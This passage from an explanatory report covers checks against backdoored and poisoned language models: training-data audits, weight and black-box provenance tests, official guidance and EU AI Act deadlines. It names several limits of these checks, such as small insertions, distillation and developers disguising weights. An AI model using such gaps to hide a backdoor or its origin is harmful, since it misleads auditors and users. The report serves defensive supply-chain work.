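Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data because the auditor has no copy of it to test, so the auditor has to retrain parts of the run and compare the weights. Retraining revealed an addition of 5% to one of the 18 segments, but Choi and colleagues say that the method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The poisoned documents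 in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a far smaller share of the training data than that addition.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording every training step. At each step, their system saves a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data. It then repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data really produces the recorded change. If undeclared data affects $k$ steps and the system checks each step with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

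$$
1 - (1-p)^k
$$

If 250 undeclared documents fall in 250 different training steps, checking a random 1% of steps has about a 92% chance of including at least one affected step. Checking 2% would raise the chance to 99.4%. The chance is lower if fewer steps are affected, and in the published tests the undeclared data was spread evenly through training.

In a test on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. A developer who wants to earn trust could accept that, but leading models are far larger. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the records.

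A third approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and model and later answers an auditor's questions about them. This suits companies that keep their data secret, but Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for most uses. One proof they cite takes just under a second per training step for a model of only 10 million parameters.

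All of these methods are designed to catch a developer who lies about the data. If an outsider poisons a web page and the developer unknowingly includes it in the declared dataset, the proof will still succeed. Someone who later finds the poisoned document can, however, use Liu and Sharma's records to check whether a model trained on it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a model's page doesn't name its base model, comparing weights may still identify it. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain much closer to its base model's than to an unrelated model's.

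*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) identifies a model's parent from a sample of its weights. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model's roughly 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the samples can be compared directly. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

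In a test on 15 models with documented origins, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one. It raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level. The tool can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, and a determined developer may be able to disguise the weights.

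The same samples can show what went into a merged model. If $y$ is the sample from the merge and $x_i$ is the sample from parent $i$, then

$$
y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1
$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share taken from each parent. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the shares to within 0.011. If one parent later turned out to have a backdoor, the users of the merge would learn how much of that parent they had, though they would still need to test whether the backdoor works.

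A company that has only online access to a model can compare answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ random prompts to a suspect model $g$ and a possible parent $f$, and measure how often they choose the same next token:

$$
\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]
$$

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares this rate with how often the suspect agrees with several control models. For example, if the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of prompts and with each control on at most 35%, it is probably a descendant.

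Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. It found 80–90% of all descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants really were. A company using it to look for products built on a backdoored base model would therefore miss between one in ten and one in five of them. The evaluation did not include developers who try to hide a model's origin.

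Newer tests use more carefully chosen evidence. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) scored eight derivatives of Mistral 7B between 0.30 and 0.60 and an unrelated model at 0.20, so the gap can be narrow. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models retaining recent training examples better than earlier ones. The test requires knowing the random order in which a developer's model was trained on its examples. If a suspect model's retention of those examples follows the same order, it probably descends from the developer's model.

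### What guidance and law require

Official guidance in the US and allied countries recommends most of these checks but does not require them. The NSA's May 2025 guidance recommends that organisations sign original datasets and every later revision, and keep a record of changes that nobody can edit undetected. It also recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly give that certificate for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

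In supply chain guidance published on 6 March 2026, NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. It also suggests fine-tuning or pruning a model to reduce the risk of poisoning. Given the mixed results described earlier, fine-tuning and pruning are poor substitutes for knowing the model's history.

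Other agencies use NIST's documents mainly for vocabulary. NSA organises its advice around the stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and NCSC-NZ links backdoors and data poisoning to entries in NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI. Both NIST documents are voluntary for most companies.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. It does not mention signatures or bills of materials, and it covers systems in areas such as employment and policing rather than every model on a hub.

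That duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Cooley adds that systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

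### Finding the affected products

Provenance records are most useful once someone has found a backdoor. Suppose researchers publish the hash of a backdoored base model. A company with bills of materials for its 40 models can search the bills for that hash in minutes. Without those records, it could run Bin Adil and Aamir's tool on all 40 models in about 80 minutes, if it has the weights and the base model is in the tool's database or can be added.

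Testing all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face at two minutes each would take one computer about twelve years, or 100 computers about six weeks. The actual time would be shorter because many models are small or are not language models. If uploaders had reliably declared their base models, Hugging Face could warn the users of every descendant the same day.

A company can also use a register of when each model version entered service to identify which stored answers to search for signs of the backdoor, and which code the model wrote during that time. Sigstore's public log can help establish when someone signed a tampered version, which would give investigators a firmer starting point for measuring how long the backdoor went undetected.

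Identifying the affected component does not end the response. The software company Grafana Labs was attacked through the TanStack packages on the day they appeared. Mandiant began investigating on 1 June, three weeks later, and found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.
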